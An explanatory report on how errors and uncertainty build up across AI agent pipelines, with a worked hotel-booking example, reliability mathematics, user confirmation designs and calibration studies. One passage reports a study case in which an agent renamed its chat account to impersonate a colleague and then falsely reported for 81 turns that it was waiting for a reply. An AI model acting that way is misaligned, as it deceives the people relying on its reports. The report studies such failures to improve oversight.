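# How uncertainty propagates through multi-stage AI agent pipelines with user confirmation steps

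## The stages of an agent pipeline and the points where users are asked to confirm

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and reading their results. It may search documents, operate a web browser, run programs, send messages or spend money. Each stage of the work builds on the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil the outcome even if every later stage works correctly. Many agents therefore stop at certain points, called confirmation steps, and wait for the user to approve, reject or correct something.

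Researchers first studied the uncertainty of language models one answer at a time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of a core set of 120 papers, found hardly any work on agents before 2024, then rapid growth into 2026. Companies have developed agent products just as quickly. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes how users can have the Chrome browser find and book accommodation.

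### One booking, four stages

Suppose an employee, Ines, asks an agent to book a hotel in Lyon for a supplier meeting on 12 and 13 May, within the company's travel policy. The agent can use the company's documents, a browser and a company card. A stage is a functional part of the pipeline, and this request needs four: retrieval, perception, planning and tool execution.

Retrieval is the search for information that the agent lacks. The agent writes a query from Ines's request, and the search returns a few passages of text. The company's files include two versions of the travel policy. The current one allows €160 a night in France and requires a refundable rate. Last year's allowed €190 and also required a refundable rate. The search ranks last year's version first, so it returns the passage with the €190 limit, which has no date, and leaves out the current version.

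The perception stage turns what is on the screen into facts the agent can use. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried out nine agents for *When Should Users Check?* and report that an agent typically works on a remote desktop and takes periodic screenshots, which a model that handles both images and text interprets to choose the next click or keystroke. In the hotel booking example, the stage receives an image of the booking page and passes on a list of hotels with prices and conditions. One entry is the Hotel Bellecour at €178 a night. On the page, "non-refundable" appears in small grey type under the price, but the agent's list omits it.

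In the planning stage, the agent uses the request, the policy passage and the list of hotels to produce a sequence of intended actions. Lin and colleagues point out that the agent has to judge these actions before carrying them out, without fully knowing how the environment will respond. The agent chooses the Bellecour, which is near the meeting and under €190. Ines did not say when she would arrive, so the agent assumes the evening before and plans two nights, 11 to 13 May. She had meant to take a morning train on the 12th.

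Tool execution turns the plan into calls to outside software that enter the dates, select the room and submit the card details. For each call, the agent decides whether to use a tool, which one, and with what arguments (the values it fills in). Lin and colleagues warn that a plausible but wrong argument can return a result that looks valid, which the agent may then treat as correct. In Ines's case, the agent carries out the plan without error, but the resulting reservation is non-refundable, is €18 a night over the limit and starts a day early.

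The stages are ordered by function more than by time. An agent may open the booking page, find that it needs a price limit, go back to the documents and then revise its plan. Many agents also have a memory that lasts from one task to the next, and if this one stores "€190 in France", the mistake will also affect Ines's colleagues. A hand-off is the passing of a result from one stage or agent to the next. In this example, the planning stage received two hand-offs, and both looked complete.

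### Steps, runs and confidence

A step is one action by the agent and the observation that follows, such as a click and the new screenshot. A run is the whole sequence of steps from the user's request to the end; many papers call it a "trajectory". A single stage can take several steps, as when the agent fills in a form field by field. Lin and colleagues write the history after step t as hₜ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), where s₀ is the starting state, each a is an action and each o is an observation. The agent chooses its next action based on this history, including any errors in it.

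A step succeeds if it reaches its local goal, and a run succeeds if it achieves the user's goal. When the agent types 11 May into the arrival field as planned, the step succeeds even though the date is wrong and the run is already failing. A run can still succeed after a failed step, for example if the agent retries a failed search. Run reliability, the probability that a run achieves the user's goal, therefore can't be determined from the success rates of the separate steps alone.

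Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is to be correct. Step confidence applies to the current action. Run confidence is the estimated probability that the whole run will succeed, and it can change after every observation. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Formally, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the agent reports, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.

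Researchers usually measure departure from this ideal with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If an agent reports 90% confidence on a hundred bookings and gets 75 right, the gap in that bin is 15 percentage points. For runs, Lin and colleagues require calibration separately at each point in the run. Otherwise, too little confidence early in a run could cancel out too much confidence near the end, making the agent appear well calibrated on average.

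An agent's confidence can be calibrated and still not help a user judge a particular booking. If an agent gets 70% of its bookings right and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but Ines can't tell whether her booking is one of the wrong ones. For the agent to pause only when it has reason to doubt a booking, its confidence must also be lower for wrong bookings than for right ones.

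### Where the uncertainty comes from

Ines's request could refer to either of two arrival nights, and more training would not help the agent determine which one she meant. This kind of ambiguity or noise in the task itself is called aleatoric uncertainty. The agent also lacks the current price limit. This is epistemic uncertainty, or missing knowledge that more data or another search could supply.

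A standard formula separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It considers many versions of a model, all compatible with the training data, and measures uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty. The entropy of the versions' averaged prediction equals the average entropy of their individual predictions (the aleatoric part) plus a term for how much the versions disagree (the epistemic part). For example, the model might have to predict whether Ines needs one night or two. If every version gives each option a 50% probability, the averaged prediction has one bit of entropy, all of it aleatoric. If half the versions are certain of one night and half are certain of two, the averaged prediction is still 50–50, but the whole bit is epistemic.

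The formula relies on disagreement between versions of a model, so it is hard to apply to a deployed language model, which has only one version. The epistemic term comes out as zero, and the formula counts the model's ignorance as noise. Researchers use substitutes, such as several lightly modified copies of one model. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful because an agent should respond to ambiguity by asking the user, and to missing knowledge by searching or handing the decision to someone else. The agent cannot choose between these responses from a single confidence score.

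Lin and colleagues add three sources that come with agents:

- **Tools and environments.** They return results that may be noisy, partial or out of date. The Bellecour's price may have changed since the page loaded. The agent can sometimes reduce this uncertainty by repeating a query or checking another site, so it does not fit neatly under either classical heading.
- **Accumulation over steps.** The €190 limit becomes a search filter, the filter produces a shortlist, and the shortlist produces a choice. By the last step nothing on the screen is a reminder that the limit was ever doubtful.
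- **Other agents.** Suppose a separate compliance agent replies that the Bellecour is within policy. The booking agent inherits whatever doubt lay behind that reply, often without any sign of it. If the two agents share a model or have read the same old file, their agreement is weak evidence.

### Forms of confirmation

A permission prompt covers a single action. In Manual mode, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a similar mode for the company's browser agent, in which the user allows or denies each action. The user sees the proposed action and its details, such as a command or a web address. These details can in principle reveal an unfamiliar site or a wrong date, but the user can't tell from them whether a well-formed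 action serves a good plan or a bad one.

In plan approval, the user reviews the agent's proposed steps before the agent carries them out. In Chrome, the user checks that Gemini's plan reflects the request and the context, then clicks a button to start. Chrome also prompts the user again before sensitive steps. Users of Claude Code's plan mode can approve the plan, edit it directly or send it back for more work. In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, the user approves a plan that names the websites and the approach. The newer panel has no plan to approve and uses automatic approval by default.

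A user can spot a misread goal, a missing step or a poor choice of source in a plan if it is specific enough. If Ines had seen "two nights from 11 May, limit €190, source: last year's policy", she could have objected to every part of it, but she couldn't have caught those errors in "find a hotel within policy and book it". No plan written before the agent opens the booking page can show that the agent will overlook the words about refunds.

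At a checkpoint, the user reviews the agent's work partway through a run. Zhou and colleagues treat checkpoints as a middle ground between confirming every step and confirming only at the end. The display varies by agent. Some list their steps with a screenshot for each, some embed the activity log in a screenshot with a slider, and some offer only a playback of screenshots. A checkpoint after the shortlist would let Ines see the candidate hotels and the limit before the agent reserved anything. It could reveal retrieval and perception errors, provided the display includes the output of those stages.

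Companies use the word "checkpoint" more loosely. Microsoft advertises that its Copilot Cowork agent pauses for approval "at key checkpoints", but the approval dialog shown in *Get started with Cowork* previews one specific action above a button such as Send or Post, which makes it a permission prompt. Agents also pause for reasons other than checking their work. Zhou and colleagues observe that an agent that stops because it needs a password is stuck, and is not asking whether its work so far is correct.

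Many products now ask users to confirm only risky actions. ChatGPT asks before actions that would be hard to undo or would commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. For connected apps such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from always asking to allowing everything, including one that lets ChatGPT read freely and ask only before it changes something. Mistral's agent similarly asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

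The user of such a product sees fewer prompts, each when an action would commit them to something, and each could reveal a wrong amount, recipient or date. But under these rules, whether an action needs confirmation depends mainly on the harm it could do, and hardly at all on the chance that the agent is mistaken. For example, if reading is exempt because it is nearly harmless, the agent can open last year's travel policy and view the booking page any number of times without a prompt.

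In a review at the end, the user sees the finished result and, usually, a trace, which is a record of what the agent did and why. Claude Code has a mode for developers who would rather read all the file changes afterwards than approve each one, and OpenAI tells users of its cloud browser to check the result and its sources before relying on them. In principle, a final review can reveal more than any earlier check because every stage has produced its output by then. But it may come too late to undo a mistake, such as booking a room that Ines cannot cancel.

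### What stands behind the prompt before payment

Just before submitting the card details, the agent stops and shows Ines a summary: Hotel Bellecour, Lyon, 11 to 13 May, two nights, €356, within travel policy. Earlier stages have already settled everything in the summary.

| In the prompt | Where it comes from | What Ines needs in order to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 May, two nights | Planning: a guess about her arrival | Her own travel plans |
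| Hotel Bellecour | Planning: a choice made under the old limit | The hotels the agent passed over |
| €356 | Perception: the price on the page, for two nights | The booking page |
| Nothing about refunds | Perception: a line the agent missed | The booking page, and a reason to look |
| Within travel policy | Retrieval: last year's document | The current policy |

Of the three errors, Ines can recognise only the wrong dates from what she already knows. If she rejects the booking because of them, the agent may well come back with one night at the same hotel, and the other two errors will remain. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) gives a similar example from Magentic-UI, an interface in which users can edit the agent's plan and must approve irreversible actions. A user buying museum tickets is asked to approve the payment, but this prevents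 a bad purchase only if the user notices that the agent has picked the wrong day or that the museum is closed on the right one.

Products differ on who completes a purchase. ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat. Gemini may ask the user to take over and complete the payment. Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make purchases in any mode, so Ines would have to pay for the room herself. One advantage of taking over is that she would see the booking page itself, including the refund terms in grey type, which a chat summary might leave out. The €160 limit is not on that page either. It was lost at the first hand-off, when retrieval passed on the wrong file.

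## How step failures combine into the failure of a whole run

Ines's booking had errors in retrieval, perception and planning, and any one of them would have spoiled it. People usually estimate how often a run avoids all such errors by multiplying the success rates of its steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the estimate for a ten-step task is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the agent would fail about two runs in three.

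The same calculation works for stages. Suppose retrieval succeeds in 95% of hotel bookings, perception in 92%, planning in 94% and tool execution in 97% (these figures are invented). The product is about 0.80, so about one booking in five goes wrong, even though no single stage fails in more than 8% of them.

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the success rate of the whole run under two assumptions. The steps must be independent, so that a failure at one doesn't change the chance of failure at another. And no later step may repair an earlier failure, so that a run succeeds exactly when every step does. If only the second assumption holds, the reliability of the four-stage booking run can be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.92. It is lowest if no two stages ever fail in the same booking, because the failure rates of 5%, 8%, 6% and 3% then add up to 22%. It is highest if the other stages fail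 only in bookings where perception, which has the 8% failure rate, also fails. For ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the range is 0 to 0.9.

### Hazard and the exact product

Leave repair aside for the moment. The hazard of a step, written λₜ for step t, is the probability that it fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. The chance that the first two steps both succeed is the chance that the first does, times the chance that the second does given that the first did. A third step multiplies this by its own chance of success given two successes, and so on to the last step, T:

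R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T)

Here R is run reliability. Lin and colleagues point out that this product is exact however strongly the steps depend on one another. The usual calculation goes wrong when it uses each step's success rate averaged over all runs, including those that had already failed.

The difference affects how a team should test its agent. A team that tests the planning stage on correct policy passages and hotel lists measures something close to 1 − λ for planning, and can multiply the result by similar figures for the other stages. If it instead counts good plans in the logs of real bookings, it includes cases where planning started from a wrong price limit.

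When the hazard is the same at every step, the formula reduces to R = (1 − λ)ᵀ. To finish 99% of 50-step runs, an agent would need a hazard of about 1 in 5,000 per step. Hazards late in a run are also hard to measure, because the estimate can only use runs that haven't already failed. With a 5% hazard, about 129 of 1,000 runs get through 40 steps without a failure, so the standard error of the estimated hazard rises from 0.7 percentage points at the first step to about 1.9 at step 41.

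It is also hard to decide what counts as a failed step, because a step can meet its local goal in a run that is already failing. Lin and colleagues consider labeling a step successful if the run can still succeed after it. The product formula then holds by definition, but nobody can observe this label during the run, and estimating it amounts to estimating the reliability of the run.

### When steps fail together

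For two steps, a short formula shows the effect of correlation. Let p₁ and p₂ be their overall success rates, and let ρ be the correlation between their outcomes: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The chance that both succeed is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of the two scores. Covariance equals correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a score with success rate p is √(p(1 − p)). So

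Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both success rates at 0.9 and ρ = 0.3, this gives 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.837, compared with 0.81 for independent steps. Positive correlation makes the run more reliable than the product suggests, even if the correlation arises because one error leads to another. The overall success rates are fixed, so when failures cluster in the same runs, more runs have no failures.

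The second step fails 7% of the time after the first succeeds and 37% of the time after the first fails. If errors can't be repaired, only the 7% of these two rates affects whether the whole run fails, because a run whose first step fails has already failed. An agent that makes many more errors after its first is therefore no less reliable than one that makes no more, provided neither can recover. When recovery is possible, the 37% rate matters too.

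### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated runs

Many agents can state a confidence at each step, but multiplying these numbers can give a miscalibrated confidence for the whole run even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1. Suppose an agent has two steps whose outcomes both depend on one toss of a fair coin. It reports 50% confidence at each step, which is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the run succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the run never succeeds.

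Their Proposition 2 limits how far the product of the true step success rates can be from run reliability, again assuming no repair. Write pₖ for the overall success rate of step k, and qₖ = 1 − λₖ for its success rate after a clean start. The error is at most the sum of the gaps |qₖ − pₖ| from the second step onwards. Each gap has a formula:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ · √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) · √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that all steps before k succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between success at step k and success at all earlier steps. In the two-step example, the gap is 0.03, so the bound is 0.03, and the actual error is 0.027. The last factor grows as Rₖ₋₁ falls, which makes the bound weak for long runs. In a 20-step run with a 10% hazard at each step, a correlation of about 0.13 is enough to push the bound above 1, where it rules out no possible error.

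Lin and colleagues compared the chance of an unbroken run of correct steps with the product of the step success rates on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, played 512 episodes across 134 games. The researchers used the benchmark's expert planner to judge each step, counting it as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan. The chance of 20 correct steps in a row was 0.622, while the product of the step success rates was 0.490. The gap of 0.132 was within the bound of 0.233. At 50 steps, the chance was 0.274 and the product was 0.139, a gap of 0.135, while the bound had grown to 0.757.

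They also compared repeated attempts at the same game, so that differences in difficulty between games could not produce the correlation. The strength of the correlation between errors depended a good deal on how an error was defined. With the lenient definition of a correct step, it was only 0.035 for Qwen and indistinguishable from zero for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. When a step had to make actual progress to count as correct, the correlation rose to 0.395 for Qwen and 0.265 for Llama.

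A second experiment removed most of the links between steps. Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, taken from school mathematics or trivia, either in one conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each of the four conditions. The correlation between errors was close to zero in three conditions. It was 0.089 when the model solved mathematics problems in one conversation, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero.

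Yet the product of the model's stated confidences was far too high in all four conditions. It implied that 65% to 91% of chains would be entirely correct, but only 29% to 42% were. The model answered 73% to 79% of individual questions correctly, while its stated confidence averaged between 90% and 98%. For the mathematics chains in one conversation, the product of stated confidences averaged 0.840, the product of the true success rates was 0.372, and the actual success rate was 0.420. Overconfidence at each step therefore added 0.468 to the estimate, while ignoring correlation subtracted only 0.048. On this evidence, anyone multiplying an agent's confidences should first check whether each is too high.

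### Runs that can recover

Real agents retry failed searches, reread pages and revise plans. A simple model of this has two states, correct and wrong. At each step an agent in the correct state makes an error with probability e, and an agent in the wrong state repairs its error with probability r. If xₜ is the chance of being in the correct state after t steps, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ(1 − e) + (1 − xₜ)r

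The probability that the agent is in the correct state settles at r / (r + e), where errors at rate e balance repairs at rate r. With an error rate of 0.05 and a repair rate of 0.20, that probability is 0.80. An agent that starts in the correct state approaches this value quickly.

| Steps | Chance of being correct, no repair | Chance of being correct, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
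| 10 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The two columns start from the same error rate, so the success rate per step is of little use for predicting long runs unless one also knows how often the agent recovers. An agent that makes errors twice as often but also recovers twice as often would settle at the same 0.80.

Irreversible actions break this balance. Suppose one error in ten is permanent, so at each step an agent in the correct state has a 0.005 probability of making a permanent error and a 0.045 probability of making a repairable one. The chance of being correct is then 0.75 after 20 steps, 0.54 after 100 and 0.36 after 200. Repair delays the decline but no longer stops it. An irreversible action also locks in any error present when the agent takes it. If Ines's agent finds the current travel policy one step after paying, it can correct its notes, but the company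 still has a non-refundable room at €178. Even without permanent errors, an agent in the model that commits at a random late step does so in the wrong state 20% of the time, including cases where it would have repaired the error later.

Repair also takes time. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models' stated confidence in their action at that step averaged more than 84%. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been, measured by the length of the plan still needed. Only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the agents using so many steps to undo the damage that too few were left to finish the task. The two-state model has no such limit, so it overestimates how often an agent with a fixed budget of steps, time or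 money will succeed.

Agents must also notice that something is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, annotated by an AI model. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample leaves out runs that agents repaired successfully, it can't be used to estimate r, but it does show that a run can fail even when it contains the right information.

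One example from Wang and colleagues involves both problems. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back. Wang and colleagues judge that returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

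### Half-lives and time horizons

Outside experiments like these, researchers seldom know whether each step was correct. They more often know whether a task succeeded and how long it would take a person. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses these data to calculate time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff estimate the time a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

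In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that these curves could be explained by a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, and in general doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. One would expect this if a long task consisted of many parts that all had to succeed and the agent seldom recovered from mistakes.

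With a constant hazard, the horizon for any reliability p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p) / ln(0.5). This multiplier is 0.32 for 80% reliability, about 1/7 for 90% and about 1/70 for 99%. Ord checked the 80% multiplier against METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

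Horizons are now much longer. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the hazard were constant, such a model would be 90% reliable on tasks of about 4.1 hours and 99% reliable on tasks of about 23 minutes. Horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, and again assuming a constant hazard, 99% reliability on 27-hour tasks would be about 22 months away.

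The 27-hour figure is itself uncertain. METR (2026) noted in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its earlier test suite, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

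### Whether the hazard stays constant

Ord presented the constant hazard as a rough starting point and noted that people did not fit it. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 0.4% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later concluded that agents probably don't have a constant hazard either, after an analysis that fitted Weibull curves. In these curves, success at length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ = 1 and declines over time if κ is smaller. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the estimates of κ for leading models lay between 0.6 and 0.9.

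The shape matters most at high reliability. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 27 hours in every column.

| Required reliability | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

These κ values come from earlier models and tasks, so the last two columns are illustrations. Still, the 99% horizon varies by a factor of almost 17 between curves with the same 50% horizon. A user who needs 99% reliability should measure the 99% horizon on short tasks rather than infer it from the 50% horizon.

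A declining curve across tasks also doesn't mean that an agent becomes safer as it works through one task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1% per step and half have 20%. At the first step the average hazard is 10.5%. By the eleventh, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the average hazard for the remaining runs is 3%, although no task has become any easier. Zhao proves that METR's kind of curve can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task. The curve is still useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent, but deciding where to place a checkpoint requires knowing how the hazard changes during a run, which the curve can't show.

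Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's earlier data and found no evidence that the hazard declines within tasks. The results pointed towards a rise for all five leading models that Zhao could test in the older data set and for three of five in the newer one. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in the newer set clearly showed a rise. The analysis also assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length.

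Zhao tested that assumption by having the model Qwen3-8B carry out chains of small calculations in which each step used the previous result. Each of 100 chains had two versions, one with 24 steps and one that continued to 48, and Zhao ran each version eight times. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop, of 31.5 percentage points, when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

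The hazard also rose within the longer runs. If it had been constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance for the first 24. For Qwen in the first experiment, the observed chance was about 50 percentage points lower than that. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to that of a short task. The task was arithmetic rather than agent work, and the fresh start depended on an intermediate result known to be correct. But the finding suggests that checking a result partway through and restarting from it could lower the hazard of later steps, as well as remove errors already made.

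An agent's own mistakes can raise its error rate too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that only execution could go wrong, then varied the proportion of errors in the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at later steps, although models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. This effect makes steps fail together, like the 37% in the two-step example, and makes recovery harder. It does not change the hazard, which covers only runs without an earlier failure.

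Designers can also deliberately lower the chance that a step fails. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had a system solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the task into single moves and sampled answers for each move until one answer led by a set number of votes. If each vote is right with probability p and the votes are independent, the winning answer is right with probability at least pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), where k is the required lead. For p = 0.99 and a lead of three, about one move in a million goes wrong, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%.

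A run therefore need not be limited in length by the reliability of each step, provided that the steps are small and errors in the votes are independent. The hotel booking meets neither condition well. If every sample reads last year's travel policy, all the votes will be for the same wrong figure, €190.

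## Where errors arise in retrieval, perception, planning and tool execution

An agent's ability to catch a mistake depends on what it can observe when the mistake enters the pipeline. A failed tool call usually produces an error message, but the outdated €190 limit appears in an ordinary sentence with no such warning.

### Retrieval

Given a question, the retrieval stage searches a collection of documents and returns a few passages, usually those most similar to the question. It fails if the collection lacks the answer, the search misses the right passage, or the returned passages are out of date or contradict one another.

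The similarity score that the search gives each passage is one signal of doubt. Lin and colleagues describe CONFLARE, a method that sets a cut-off for this score using questions whose supporting passages are already known. The cut-off can be chosen so that the supporting passage stays in the results for at least 90% of new questions, if those questions resemble the ones used to set it. But both versions of the travel policy would pass, because the score only measures whether a passage is on the right subject, and both are about hotel limits in France.

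The model's word probabilities provide another signal. With FLARE, also in the survey, the model drafts its next sentence and searches again if any word falls below a set probability. This can work when the model lacks a fact. But once last year's policy is in its context, the model can easily copy €190 and probably gives it a high probability, so a second search is unlikely.

Many agents rely instead on stated confidence, which retrieved text can distort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters questions from four sets, along with three Wikipedia passages found by a search engine. The average calibration error was between 41 and 58 percentage points, depending on the model and the search method. Confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right. The average AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher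 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was between 0.55 and 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

To find the cause, the researchers then had two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of similar size, answer each question with either the correct passage alone or the correct passage and two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence, as did adding passages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer. The irrelevant passages also lowered AUROC by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for DeepSeek.

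Passages that contradicted the correct one harmed calibration the most, raising calibration error by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for DeepSeek. The models gave one of the competing answers with about the same average confidence as when there was no contradiction.

Confidence does seem to change when no passage supports the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that with ten unhelpful passages, accuracy generally fell, confidence became more spread out and calibration worsened. When one of the ten passages supported the answer, the model was very well calibrated, and increasing the unhelpful passages from nine to nineteen made no significant difference. This fits poorly with the finding that two irrelevant passages are enough to do harm. The studies used different questions, which may explain part of the disagreement.

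An agent therefore has some chance of noticing that a document is missing, but an outdated document is harder to notice. Liu and colleagues did not test outdated documents, but last year's policy reads just like a passage that answers the question, so the model would probably be as confident as if it had the current version.

Lin and colleagues separate missing knowledge from conflict between sources because an agent should respond to the first by searching again and to the second by comparing the sources or passing the question on. Liu and colleagues instead trained models to disregard conflicting passages and answer from what the models had learned in training. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples of this rule and two related ones reduced calibration error by 10.9% on similar questions and 8.0% on others. The rule suits trivia questions, but no model learned the hotel limit of Ines's company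 in training. If the search had returned both policies, her agent would have needed to compare their dates or ask her.

The planning stage receives an outdated sentence such as "Hotels in France: up to €190 a night". The sentence is clear, on topic and specific, and the agent has no reason to treat it differently from a current one.

### Perception

The perception stage takes a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the arrival date", then has to read the screen and find where to click. Lin and colleagues distinguish grounding uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the agent has found the right element, from decision uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the action is the right one. For example, an agent can correctly choose 11 May but click on 12 May.

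Suppose an agent's log shows that it entered July 4, but the screen shows July 9. The log records what the agent assumed it had done, so a later stage that relies on it will continue with the wrong date. To catch the error, the agent has to compare the log with the screen, which it can easily do by rereading the date field after filling it in. Zhou and colleagues note that most errors, such as a click on the wrong element or a page that fails to load, go unnoticed at the time. The agent then carries on or stops without recovering.

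Clicks on the wrong element are common on crowded screens. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models one attempt per screen and counted a click as correct if it landed inside the target's box. On ScreenSpot-v2, a set of everyday apps and websites, the open model POINTS-GUI-G-8B hit the target in 95.5% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 87.0%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses professional software with small buttons, they scored 58.3% and 36.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 50% on all four sets in the benchmark. These figures don't show how often current products fail, because newer models have replaced the three commercial models and a working agent can look again after a miss.

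According to *SafeGround* (2026), most models that locate screen elements return a single point with no measure of uncertainty. Confidence can still be computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens (words, digits and other pieces of text) in its answer. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) did this for two open models on 1,581 tasks in professional software and 1,272 in consumer apps and websites.

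| Model | Screens | Average token confidence | Clicks on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B | Consumer | 95.2% | 94.5% |
| MAI-UI-8B | Professional | 93.9% | 49.4% |
| EvoCUA-8B | Consumer | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| EvoCUA-8B | Professional | 83.3% | 35.2% |

Accuracy fell by 45 percentage points or more between the two kinds of screen, but confidence barely changed. A developer who checked calibration only on consumer websites would find little miscalibration in either model.

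Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the models express a location. A model writes the coordinates of its click as digits, such as 502. Uncertainty between 502 and 508 probably won't change which button the click lands on, but uncertainty between 502 and 602 may. Averaging uncertainty over all the tokens in the answer gives the units digit as much weight as the hundreds digit and mixes both with the surrounding text.

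Their remedy is to measure the entropy H of each digit and weight it by the digit's place value. For a three-digit coordinate, the uncertainty is

(100 · H_hundreds + 10 · H_tens + H_units) / 111

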